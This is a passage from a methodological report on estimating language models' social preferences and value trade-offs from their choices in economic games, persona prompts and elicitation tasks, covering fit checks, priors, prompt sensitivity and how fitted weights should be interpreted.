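The researchers made 500 scenarios for each game by varying the number of rounds, the returns, the initial payoff gap, the environmental stakes and the partner's rule. They ran 400 scenarios once and the other 100 ten times each to measure how much choices vary. In some public goods scenarios, contributing helps the partner but harms the environment, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment, two motives that usually lead to the same action.

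Each model played without special instructions and also under 24 personas, which are short descriptions of what the model should prioritize. One persona tells the model to prioritize only its own money, another only the environment, and others combine goals, including a preference for *larger* payoff gaps. The prompts describe these priorities in words, without numerical weights. Three models, three games and 25 conditions give 225 separate fits.

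The same models and personas also completed 15 elicitation tasks, ten established and five new. The tasks had 220 menus in total, with choices such as splitting tokens with a passive recipient, giving tokens to an environmental charity or paying to retire emission permits. Each task is a single-round decision, so besides the same utility, the fit uses only precision and lapses.

### Generous in elicitation tasks, selfish in games

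Without a persona, the elicitation tasks and the games give very different values. In the elicitation tasks, all three models divide the material weight about equally between themselves and the recipient, whereas the fitted $\theta_a$ is close to zero in all three games. The environmental weight is high in the elicitation tasks but much lower in the games, and it is close to zero for every model in the common-pool game. Inequality has little weight in either setting.

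Poor planning could explain part of this gap, so the researchers looked separately at the final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for. They used the elicitation fits to predict the choices in those rounds. In all nine combinations of model and game, the language models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money and left their partner with little.

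False beliefs can't easily explain the gap in that game either. Contributing a token in the last round lowers the giver's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, so a model that valued both payoffs equally should usually contribute, even if it expected the partner to contribute nothing.

High payoffs for the partner don't show altruism in the other two games, because a selfish player often has good reason to act in ways that benefit the partner. In the collective-risk game, suppose the players are $d$ tokens short of the threshold, and missing it carries a probability $r$ of losing a fraction $\ell$ of what each player keeps. A selfish player gains by covering the shortfall if $d < 10r\ell$. With a 90% risk of losing everything, any shortfall below 9 tokens is worth covering. In one version of the common-pool game, a player who exerts effort $x$ while the partner exerts 4 earns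 $10 + 0.2x(8-x)$. A selfish player does best with an effort of 4, which earns 13.2, while the maximum effort of 10 earns only 6.

The elicitation tasks and the games still differ in several ways besides strategy. The tasks refer to an environmental charity or real emission permits, whereas the games use an abstract environmental score, and a model could reasonably give more weight to the permits. The recipient in an elicitation task is a person, while the partner in a game follows a fixed rule stated in the prompt, so a model might give less weight to the partner's earnings. The paper's supplement specifies low reasoning effort for the elicitation tasks but gives no setting for the games.

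Reasoning before answering can greatly change a model's choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three larger models always cooperated in this game when they had to answer directly. When they reasoned step by step, Llama-70B switched almost entirely to defection, and two Qwen models also shifted towards defection but varied widely between runs. A fit to the direct answers would make all three models look highly altruistic, while a fit to Llama-70B's answers after reasoning would make it look selfish.

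The gap between elicitation tasks and games therefore seems real for these three models and these prompts, but its cause is uncertain. Running both kinds of task with the same reasoning setting, description of the other party and environmental cause would show how much of the gap comes from strategic interaction.

### How well the fit recovers a persona

The personas provide a rough check on the fitted weights, because the researchers know which weights they intended each prompt to produce. Across all the weights, the correlation between the intended and fitted values is 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. In the games, the average $\theta_a$ is 0.05 for personas told to care only about their own money and 0.93 for those told to care only about the partner's.

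Intended and fitted weights can correlate highly even when the fits don't distinguish well between similar weights, because many of the intended weights are extreme. The table gives the average fitted material weight for each intended weight.

| Intended material weight | Games | Elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

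The two middle levels are nearly the same in the games, yet the correlation across these four averages is 0.99. The fit can distinguish a persona that cares only about money from one that doesn't care about money, but these averages don't show that it can distinguish a weight of one third from one half.

The middle targets are also somewhat arbitrary. One prompt describes the model as caring strongly about both its own material well-being and the environment, and the researchers assign a weight of one half to each. This makes one environmental unit worth one token, a rate that has no basis in the prompt. A model that treats a unit as worth two tokens, which gives an environmental weight of 0.67, would follow the instruction just as well. Departures from the extreme targets are easier to interpret, because "only the environment matters" has a clear numerical meaning.

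The results for the purely environmental persona are surprisingly uneven by that standard. Its average environmental weight should be 1, but it is 0.985 in the collective-risk game, 0.945 in the elicitation tasks, 0.879 in the public goods game and only 0.423 in the common-pool game. If the rest of the weight were material, an environmental unit would be worth about 66 tokens at a weight of 0.985 and about 0.7 tokens at 0.423.

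The language models may have followed this persona less closely in the common-pool game, but the game could also be part of the reason. In some scenarios, an agent that cares only about the environment has no reason to prefer one action over another, because the resource will collapse whatever it does. This happens, for example, when the resource starts at 5 units and the partner takes 3, since it collapses if 2.5 or fewer are left. The planner used in the fit also calculates exactly how the stock will change over several rounds, so a language model that tried to protect the resource but miscalculated could look as if it cared about money. Abels and colleagues list such explanations without choosing between them.

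A persona is therefore a weaker check on the fitting method than a simulated agent, whose parameters are known. If the fitted weight differs from the one the persona was meant to produce, either the language model didn't follow the prompt or the method estimated the weight incorrectly, and the estimate alone can't show which.

The elicitation tasks have the opposite weakness. In these tasks, personas told to give the environment no weight still have an average environmental weight of 0.21, compared with 0.03 in the games. Perhaps the models tended to donate to a good cause even when their persona would have refused.

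### Do the extra parameters predict choices better?

A prediction test can show whether departures from the instructed preferences are more than estimation error. Abels and colleagues divided the scenarios into four parts, fitted the model to three and predicted choices in the fourth. They compared the full model with four restricted versions.

| Restricted version | Preferences | Behavioral parameters |
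|---|---|---|
| A | As instructed | Perfect planning, almost no noise |
| B | As instructed | All fitted |
| C | As instructed | Perfect planning, precision fitted |
| D | Fitted | Perfect planning, almost no noise |

The full model generally predicted better than all four versions. The comparison with version B is the most informative about preferences, because both models can represent the same imperfections. The full model predicted better than version B in every game on all six measures, so the departures from the instructed weights reflect a pattern that recurs in new scenarios. That pattern could still be a habit or a misunderstanding of the game that the utility represents as a preference.

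The comparison with version D is weaker evidence for the five behavioral parameters. "Almost no noise" means a precision of 10,000, at which a contribution one token away from the best one has a probability of about $e^{-400}$ if the token is worth 0.4. No language model is that consistent, so version D is at a severe disadvantage on any measure that scores probabilities. However, the full model also picked the most likely action more accurately.

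None of the four versions is an ordinary softmax model, with fitted preferences, perfect planning and a fitted precision. So it's unclear how much discounting, one-step planning, repetition and lapses improve predictions once the model has a realistic amount of noise. Testing a softmax model would be valuable because a simpler model that predicted equally well would have fewer parameters that could absorb the effect of a preference. The published comparisons also don't show which of the imperfections matters most.

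#### Predicting one game from another

The researchers also used the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in the others without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of version A, which is given the instructions and assumes nearly perfect decisions. The transferred models usually predicted the most likely action at least as accurately as version A. They were modestly less accurate for Qwen when transferred to the common-pool game, and for Muse when transferred from the common-pool game to the public goods game.

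Transferred models also gave higher probabilities to the observed choices than version A did in every comparison. The paper attributes the size of this advantage mainly to version A being nearly certain of its predictions, so that it is penalized heavily whenever a language model does anything other than the predicted best action. Results for payoffs and environmental outcomes were mixed. For example, every model transferred from the common-pool game to the public goods game predicted them less accurately than version A.

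The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two games, for all three models and on all six measures. This may be because it shares a feature with each of them. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the common-pool game.

Across personas, the weights fitted in one game generally correlated with those fitted in another about as strongly as the instructed weights did, and sometimes more strongly. For the environmental and material weights, the elicitation tasks usually predicted the weights in a game less well than another game did. Watching an assistant play a related game is therefore probably a better way to predict how it will negotiate or share a resource than giving it a set of isolated choices. However, all three games use similar descriptions and the same 11 possible actions, so they are much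 more like each other than like a real negotiation.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They used short games, one description of each game and one wording of each persona. Their utility function leaves out possible motives such as keeping a promise or punishing a partner who gave too little. They also state that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making, which agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

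### When the partner's behavior is unknown

Outside a scripted game, the language model isn't told the other player's rule, so it has to guess what that player will do. Level-k models are one of several ways economists model such guesses. As *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) explains, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. Suppose each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 picks 33 and level 2 picks 22. All of them want to win, so the difference between 33 and 22 reflects their beliefs about the other players, not their preferences.

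In quantal response equilibrium, every player makes errors according to the softmax choice rule but correctly anticipates how noisy the others are, whereas level-k players can be wrong about each other. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (2026) uses this equilibrium to estimate how rational AI agents are under strategic uncertainty. It argues that short stories testing whether a model understands what someone else believes are a poor substitute, partly because the model may have seen them in training.

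In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2024) applied level-k and related models to six language models in three classic games. The three reasoning models clearly outperformed the three standard ones and often matched or exceeded people. Researchers who fit social preferences without accounting for this difference could easily mistake a change in strategic skill for a change in values.

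Fixed beliefs could cause a similar mistake in repeated games. People typically contribute less to a common fund as the rounds go on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* hypothesizes that language models don't show this decline because they don't revise their beliefs about the other players. If so, a model that kept contributing after everyone else had stopped might look generous when it had only failed to update its beliefs.

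Researchers can also estimate a model's beliefs about the other player from its choices. According to Abels and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered language models' hidden assumptions about their opponents' reasoning from choices in normal-form games, in which both players move once, at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. Scripted games don't require this estimate because they announce the partner's rule, whereas estimating beliefs adds unknowns to the fit. Cooperation might come from altruism or from expecting the other player to reciprocate, so an estimate of beliefs depends on what the fit assumes about preferences.

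Asking about beliefs separately from choices can reduce this ambiguity. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes a study in which GPT-4o played sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games in both roles. The researchers recorded its beliefs and actions, then estimated its social preferences. In the two-round example, asking "How many tokens will your partner give next?" could distinguish the selfish agent with a false belief from the short-sighted one, even though they make identical choices.

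Using a model's stated beliefs to estimate its preferences works only if those beliefs guide its choices. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) separately tests whether models can follow known rules, infer an opponent's beliefs and use a correct belief supplied in the prompt. GPT-5.4 followed the supplied rules almost exactly and made better choices when given a correct belief. The paper concludes that supplied beliefs guide decisions more reliably than the beliefs models report on their own. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures beliefs both by asking the model and by probing its activations, in games where the opponent has a hidden strategy, card or identity. If the two measurements disagree, a researcher has to decide which to use in the utility calculation, and that decision may affect the fitted altruism.

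## Checking a fit before relying on it

Every fitting method described so far returns a weight for any set of answers, including answers picked at random. A careful analyst therefore looks for ways the fit could fail, starting with checks that need no new answers from the language model and ending with those that need the most.

### Recovering weights that are already known

In a parameter recovery test, the analyst chooses true values for the weight and the precision, simulates answers from the choice model, fits the model to those answers, and compares the estimates with the true values. The simulation should use the same menus and number of answers as the real experiment and cover the whole plausible range of weights.

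The two cake menus from the start of the report do badly on this test. An agent with an honesty weight of 0.75 and a precision of 2 gives the honest answer 73% of the time on the first menu and 78% on the second, and the fit estimates the weight on kindness from that difference. With 100 answers per menu, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the second rate is below the first in about 22% of simulated experiments. The fit then returns a negative weight on kindness, even though the agent gives kindness a quarter of the total weight. With 1,000 answers per menu, this happens less than 1% of the time.

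It helps to repeat the test with a very large number of simulated answers. If the estimates are still wrong, more data won't fix them, and the menus or the fitting procedure must change. In the mushroom task, for example, this test would have revealed the search limit that probably inflated GPT-4's helpfulness weight.

If overestimates of one parameter regularly come with underestimates of another, the data mainly determine a combination of the two. The analyst should report that combination.

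Simulated agents that break the model's assumptions are useful too. Simulating a speaker that requires both truth and helpfulness, as GPT-4 Turbo seemed to, would have shown beforehand that the fit gives such a speaker a helpfulness weight near zero.

Bayesian fits also need a check on the sampler. Abels and colleagues ran four chains and aimed for a value below 1.01 on a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A higher value means the chains haven't converged on the same distribution. Passing this check shows only that the sampler probably explored the possible parameter values properly, and the estimates can still be far from the true values. Neither they nor Murthy and colleagues report a recovery test on simulated agents, although both fit models in which one parameter can partly substitute for another.

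### Comparing the fit with simpler models

A parameter is worth interpreting only if the model predicts worse without it. For the cake menus, the simpler model for comparison describes an agent that gives kindness no weight and therefore gives the honest answer at the same rate on both menus.

Suppose the language model gives 73 honest answers out of 100 on the first menu and 78 on the second. Adding a weight on kindness raises twice the log-likelihood by about 0.7. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), used earlier to compare formulas for risk, penalizes the extra parameter by $\ln 200$, or 5.3. The simpler model therefore has the better BIC, even though the answers match the rates expected from an agent with a kindness weight of 0.25. With 1,000 answers per menu, the simpler model would still be slightly better, because the improvement would be 6.8 and the penalty 7.6. The language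 model may still value kindness, but these menus don't provide enough evidence to claim that it does.

Some of the rival models should not involve values. A model that always favors the first option takes a minute to fit, as does one that agrees to speak 75% of the time whatever the statement. The 75% model would have explained base Mixtral's answers about as well as Mixtral's supposed preference for helpfulness.

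### Predicting new scenarios

Held-out prediction tests whether a fitted choice model also predicts answers that weren't used to fit it. The result depends on which score the analyst uses. If a language model gives the honest answer 73% of the time, a choice model that predicts 73% and one that predicts 99% are equally accurate, because both make the honest answer the more likely one. Their average negative log probabilities differ, at 0.58 for the first and 1.25 for the overconfident second, where lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69. Abels and colleagues also check calibration by sorting predicted probabilities into ten bins and comparing the probabilities in each bin with how often the predicted actions occurred.

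#### Why random parameters are a weak baseline

Murthy and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.03 for their fitted politeness model and 0.06 for the same model with random parameters. They drew the random precisions from a distribution with a mean of 2. Only about 13% of such draws reach 3.5, roughly the average fitted precision for Anthropic's models, and under 2% reach 6.2, the average for Google's. Most of the random versions therefore spread their predictions too evenly over the eight phrases. The fitted model could achieve a lower error by concentrating its predictions on fewer phrases, even if its weights on information, kindness and impression were poor.

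The fitted model's average error of 0.03 is also hard to judge without a baseline. A uniform guess, which gives every phrase a probability of 12.5%, has an error of 0.109 if the language model always picks the same phrase for a given rating. If the language model divides its answers evenly among three phrases, the uniform guess has an error of only 0.026, slightly lower than the fitted model's average.

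A much stronger baseline is a table of the language model's own choices. For each star rating, the table predicts that new answers will follow the shares observed in the training answers. The table has 35 free numbers, compared with the politeness model's four fitted parameters, so its predictions will be noisy in small samples. With plenty of answers, however, they come close to the best possible predictions from the star rating alone. If the politeness model then predicts nearly as well as the table, its formula captures most of how the answers depend on the star rating. If it does much worse, its weights belong to a formula that the language model doesn't follow closely.

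Two other baselines would test the weights more directly. Both fit the precision, but one uses random weights and the other uses weights fitted to people. The second would show whether weights fitted to the language model predict its answers better than people's weights do.

#### Thirteen vignettes, 104 counts

The number of answers can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. Murthy and colleagues combined 13 vignettes, such as the cake and the poem, with ten pairs of names. This gave 130 prompts for each star rating, and they used 104 of them (80%) for fitting. They averaged the language model's choices over these prompts and converted the averages back into 104 counts, so a 32.3% share for "not good" became 34 counts. The fit then treats all 104 as independent choices.

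Replacing Ann and Bob with two other names probably has little effect on a language model's answers. If the model always answers a given vignette the same way, there are only 13 independent observations, not 104, and the intervals should be wider by a factor of $\sqrt{104/13}$, or about 2.8. For a share of 32.3%, the 95% interval would grow from 23–41% to 7–58%.

The factor of 2.8 is an upper limit. If $r$ is the correlation between answers to the same vignette, and each vignette supplies eight answers, the factor is $\sqrt{1+7r}$. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 2.1, and a correlation of zero leaves the intervals unchanged. An analyst can avoid guessing $r$ by resampling whole vignettes, refitting the model each time and measuring the spread of the estimates, although 13 vignettes is a small number to resample from.

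The same dependence weakens the held-out test. Since 104 isn't a multiple of ten, the split can't have kept all ten versions of every vignette together, so at least some of the held-out answers concerned a cake or a poem that also appeared in the fitting data with other names. Abels and colleagues used a stricter split, keeping all repetitions of a scenario in the same part of the data, along with variants that differed only in the environmental stakes. For the elicitation tasks, they held out one whole task at a time, and in one version of the test they also removed training menus with identical payoffs.

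### Near-unanimous answers and the choice of prior

If a language model gives the honest answer 52 times out of 52, the observed rate is 100%, but the true probability could be lower. The 95% lower bound is the probability $p$ at which 52 honest answers in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$p^{52} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.944$$

In a choice between a purely honest and a purely kind answer, the log odds of the honest answer are $\beta(2w-1)$, where $\beta$ is the precision and $w$ is the honesty weight. If the probability of the honest answer is at least 0.944, its log odds are at least about 2.8. With a precision of 5, $2w-1$ must then be above about 0.56, and $w$ above about 0.78. The answers set no upper limit on $w$. A weight of 0.9 would produce 52 honest answers out of 52 in 39% of experiments, and a weight of 1 would do so in 70%, so the data barely distinguish the two weights.

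This bound also assumes that the precision is known. The table shows how much it depends on that assumption.

| Precision | Lower bound on the honesty weight |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.57 |

A Bayesian fit to the same 52 answers will still return a single number, but the prior largely determines it. With a precision of 5 and a flat prior between 0 and 1, the average honesty weight is 0.92. If the analyst expects a balance and instead uses a bell-shaped prior centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average is 0.86. If the language model had given 38 honest answers and 14 kind ones, the same change of prior would have moved the estimate by less than 0.01.

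An analyst should therefore refit with at least two other defensible priors and report how far the estimates move. If they move a lot, the best remedy is usually a harder menu, in which the kind answer is more attractive, because another 52 answers to the same question would add very little.

A flat prior isn't necessarily neutral. Abels and colleagues note in their supplement that their flat prior on the weights implies a prior on the exchange rate between money and the environment with a median of one and a long right tail. The prior probability that an environmental unit is worth more than nine tokens is 10%. A prior flat on the logarithm of the exchange rate, over some chosen range, would be just as easy to defend and could give different estimates for a persona whose choices were nearly unanimous.

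### Repeating the experiment under new conditions

A fit can pass all the checks so far even if the answers all come from one badly worded question. The next step is to collect new answers with other wordings, option orders and sampling settings.

Changing the temperature provides an unusually clean test of a fit. For single-token answers, halving the temperature should double the fitted precision and leave the weight unchanged. If the weight also changes, the fitted weight is partly capturing noise rather than preference. The test works only if the software samples from all the tokens. A common setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability, so an answer with a 3% chance never appears and the fitted precision is too high.

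In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how much question format changes the cultural values that language models appear to hold. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the four options and asked for either the option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of the distance between neighboring options, but it is enough to make a language model look closer to a different country.

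In a second experiment, the same models judged pairs of cover letters. GPT-4o had made each pair by rewriting one letter in two contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The table shows how many of the six average preferences shifted significantly when the researchers changed the task.

| Change | Dimensions that shifted | Effect sizes where significant |
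|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 3 of 6 | 0.08–0.17 |
| A scale with four, five or six points | 5 of 6 | 0.04–0.09 |
| Judging as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | 0.29–0.37 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 3 of 6 | 0.28–0.77 |

The significance tests are more trustworthy than the effect sizes. For the changes with two versions, Khan and colleagues' formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the ratings before subtracting, so two conditions that both average 0.5 but contribute 70% and 30% of the ratings would have an apparent effect of 0.2. The change of role is less trivial than the researchers suggest, since a career coach might reasonably like a letter that a hiring manager doesn't. It is harder to think of a good reason for the number of points on the scale to matter.

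#### A "no preference" option

Khan and colleagues also revisited Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare all pairs of the same 11 countries, in both orders and three times each. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" every time.

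Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias results largely from the forced choice. But the unanimous neutral answers don't establish that GPT-4o has no bias. If it picks the neutral option whenever two utilities differ by less than some threshold, the answers show only that every gap is below that threshold, which could be large. GPT-4o may also have learned that "no preference" is the proper reply to such a question. Still, the result is another reason not to use the ten-to-one exchange rate to predict what GPT-4o would do when it is free to treat people equally.

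#### Personas and other studies

Prompts that assign a persona introduce further variation. Khan and colleagues asked the five models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries would. The models' answers differed from people's answers by 6.1 times the typical distance between people from different countries. Optimizing the prompt on half the questions reduced this to 1.9 times. Even then, people from another country approximated the target country better than a language model told to represent it.

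Abels and colleagues cite five other recent studies as evidence that language models' choices vary with option order, elicitation protocol, persona, reasoning setting and presentation. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) is about order effects. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) and Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compare models' stated values with their choices or actions, and Mahajan and colleagues (2026) examine how the elicitation protocol affects the gap between the two. The fifth is Zhou and Ackerman's experiment that used preferred outcomes as rewards, described earlier.

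#### Turning the variation into an interval

Researchers can include this variation in the reported uncertainty by treating each wording as one observation. Buchanan and Foster's three prompts gave risk aversion estimates of 0.0114, 0.0043 and 0.0043 for Ministral. A standard 95% interval for the average over wordings runs from −0.003 to 0.017, which includes risk-seeking values. For Qwen 3 (8B), the estimates were 0.0031, 0.0033 and 0.0036, and the interval runs from 0.0027 to 0.0040. These limits are rough because there were only three wordings and they weren't randomly sampled. They still show that risk aversion is a fairly stable description of Qwen in this task but an unreliable one of Ministral.

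With so many formats available, a researcher could also pick the one that gives the most striking result. Khan and colleagues present their two scales partly to demonstrate this danger. They recommend that researchers register their design before collecting answers, and that those researchers or others then look for variations that overturn the conclusion.

### Testing on models with a known training objective

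Simulated agents follow the choice model exactly, which no language model does. A more realistic test uses a language model trained toward a known objective. Buchanan and Foster did this by training Llama to have a chosen attitude to risk, but they tested it on the same kind of menu used in training.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a training reward from the text a model writes. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, rewarding them for less toxic text. Then they fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of the numbers the model computes as it reads a text. They adjusted the weights until non-toxic texts scored higher than toxic ones, with a larger penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

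The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of 500 sentences not used in the fit for the smaller model, and 89% for the larger one. The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On one test, the smaller model's share of toxic output fell from 5.6% to 4.1%, compared with 4.2% under the original reward. The larger model's share fell from 6.8% to 6.1%, the same as under the original reward.

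These results are encouraging but don't show that the method could uncover an unknown objective. The researchers trained it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, so they had already specified which property to look for. A useful baseline would be the same weighted sum trained on toxicity labels without any text from the rewarded model. If the baseline did equally well, the good scores would be weak evidence about the training reward.

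The recovered rewards also classified the sentences slightly better than the original reward did. This means the recovery was imperfect, because a perfect copy would have repeated the original's mistakes. Agreement with the original reward, including on the sentences it gets wrong, is therefore a better measure of recovery than agreement with the toxicity labels.

The magnitudes of the recovered rewards are a bigger problem for measuring trade-offs. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the fitting procedure. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards classified toxicity about equally well, but their magnitudes differed. Some penalized toxic text heavily, while others mostly gave high scores to harmless text. A trade-off between toxicity and, say, usefulness depends on these magnitudes. The researchers see the variation as an advantage, because a developer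 can choose the version that suits the application.

Even a known training reward doesn't fix the weights that a choice model should return. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as it did here. If training reaches the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward $R$ divided by the strength $k$ of the penalty. For two answers A and B,

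$$\text{log odds after} = \text{log odds before} + \frac{R_A - R_B}{k}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the honest answer 27% of the time and the trained model gives it 73% of the time. The log odds have moved from −1 to 1, so the reward contributed 2. A fit to the trained model alone would give only 1, because that model's choices reflect both the reward and the starting model's tendencies. Fitting both models and subtracting the first result from the second removes the effect of those tendencies.

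To test directly whether a fit recovers value trade-offs, researchers could train several copies of one model on different mixtures of honesty and kindness, with honesty weights of, say, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Another team, without knowing the mixtures, would then fit a choice model to the copies' choices in new kinds of scenario. If the fitted weights differed from the starting model's in line with the trained weights, researchers would have much better reason to trust the same method on a commercial assistant.

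### What a published fit should report

Readers can repeat most of these checks themselves if a paper includes:

- the exact model version, the temperature and any limit on which tokens can be sampled
- the reasoning setting and how the researchers set it (Abels and colleagues obtained "low" effort from two of their models with a system message and from the third with a software option)
- every prompt, with the option orders and alternative wordings
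- the number of distinct scenarios, separately from the number of repetitions
- the number of invalid answers and what happened to them (Murthy and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which option a malformed answer meant)
- the raw choice rates for each menu
- the utility formula, the scaling of each score, the priors and any search limits
- the results of parameter recovery with the same menus and number of answers
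- held-out scores for the fitted model, its simpler rivals and a table of observed choices, with whole scenarios held out
- the estimates for each wording, intervals that treat scenarios as the independent units, and bounds in place of single estimates where the answers are nearly unanimous

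## What a fitted weight says about a model's values

Suppose a fit has passed these checks and gives an assistant a weight of 0.75 on honesty and 0.25 on kindness. The table lists four ways people could interpret the 0.75, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Meaning of the 0.75 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | It describes the answers in this experiment | A fit that beats simpler rivals and names the right values |
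| Prediction | It predicts answers in situations nobody has tested yet | Correct predictions for new kinds of task, made in advance |
| Mechanism | It corresponds to something inside the model that causes the answers | A change to the model's activations that shifts its choices by the amount the weight implies |
| Value | The model holds honesty as a value and counts it three times as heavily as kindness | All of the above across prompts and personas, plus an account of what holding a value involves |

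The word "preference" fits all four rows, so it is easy to mistake the top row for the bottom one. To prevent this, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) states that it uses the word descriptively and takes no position on whether models have subjective experience or moral status.

### When brevity passes for kindness

Even the summary claim can be wrong, because a fit divides the weight among only the values that the researcher named. If some other value drives the choices, the fit attributes its influence to the named values.

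A hypothetical language model gives weight to honesty and brevity but none to kindness. Each unit of honesty adds 1.5 to an answer's log odds, and each unit of brevity adds 0.5. A second model has the 0.5 coefficient on kindness instead of brevity. The table lists the scores for honesty, kindness and brevity, in that order.

| Honest answer | Kind answer | Honest, if kindness counts | Honest, if brevity counts |
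|---|---|---|---|
| "Dry, far too sweet and burnt at the edges" (1, 0, 0) | "Lovely" (0, 1, 1) | 73% | 73% |
| "A bit dry" (1, 0.5, 0.5) | "Lovely" (0, 1, 1) | 78% | 78% |
| "Awful" (1, 0, 1) | "Lovely, I would happily eat another slice right now" (0, 1, 0) | 73% | 88% |

On the first two menus, the kinder answer is also the shorter one, so the two models behave identically. A researcher who fits weights for only honesty and kindness will get a kindness weight of 0.25 for both. Even though one model chooses only by brevity, this fits its choices perfectly and would do the same on new menus of the same sort. The models choose differently only on the third menu, where the compliment is long and the criticism is short.

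Adding the third menu without including a term for brevity makes the estimates worse. With equal numbers of answers to all three menus, the best fit for the brevity-driven model gives kindness a coefficient of about −0.35, as if the model avoided kind answers. The coefficient for honesty drops from 1.5 to about 1.1, although the model's honesty has not changed.

The researcher can avoid this by scoring brevity and including it in the utility, or by making both answers equally long. Equal lengths keep the estimated ratio between honesty and kindness accurate, but the researcher then can't tell how much brevity matters. If the true coefficients were 1.5 for honesty, 0.5 for kindness and 2 for brevity, fitting choices between equally long answers would still give weights of 0.75 for honesty and 0.25 for kindness, even though brevity matters more than honesty.

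Ratios are therefore safer to report than shares. In their supplement, Abels and colleagues warn that part of any negative relation between their environmental and inequality weights comes from the formula, because a larger share for one leaves less for the other.

An influence omitted from a choice model can be mistaken for a value, as when base Mixtral's habit of saying yes looked like helpfulness in the mushroom task. Yoon and colleagues included a small penalty for longer phrases in their politeness model, but the utility Murthy and colleagues give for language models has no such term. Researchers can look for omitted influences by checking whether length, formality or position predicts which answers the fitted choice model gets wrong.

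### Does "saving face" describe a language model?

A fitted weight can also capture a real pattern but have a misleading name. Murthy and colleagues describe people who call a one-star cake "not amazing" as saving face, because the phrase helps the speaker's image and spares the listener's feelings while still conveying some information. Yoon and colleagues' comparison of cognitive models supported this reading for people. Fitting the same formula to a language model's choices will also produce a weight on the impression the speaker makes, but that doesn't show that the language model is saving face.

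One reason to doubt that a fitted weight reflects the model's own values is that a third of the prompts asked what a named speaker would say. A model that predicted people well would reproduce human face-saving even if it had no concern for its own image.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this kind of mismatch is general. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and warn that researchers are biased toward seeing human-like things in networks. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a 2017 OpenAI network whose activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text. They would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody yet understands.

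They also discuss the objection that existing words are enough because we can describe any new concept at length. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas, as anyone who had to do without the word "house" would find. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. They point to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised top players and whose underlying idea remains unclear.

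New words seem less necessary for fitted weights, because the formula already defines each weight precisely. The risk comes from calling the weight on the impression "saving face", and researchers can test whether that name fits. A person who wants to look kind should care less about how they look when their feedback is anonymous. If a language model's weight on the impression stayed the same after the prompt said that the listener would never learn who had spoken, "saving face" would be a poor name for it.

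*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) uses a similar method to test another theory of human choice, which predicts that people choose premium products more often when buying for pleasure than when buying for practical use. Every language model tested shifted in that direction, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option after a pleasure-related cue as after a practical one.

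The effects were less humanlike in size. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised them by only 36%, although similar changes have substantial effects on people. Much of the difference arose because practical cues reduced a default preference for premium products. The human category therefore predicted the direction of the models' shifts but not their size, which a fitted weight is meant to measure.

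### Do elicited preferences predict later conduct?

The prediction claim needs evidence from tasks unlike those used in the fit. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' stated values with their decisions in medical diagnosis. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. The researchers prompted the models for the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition, and separately for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

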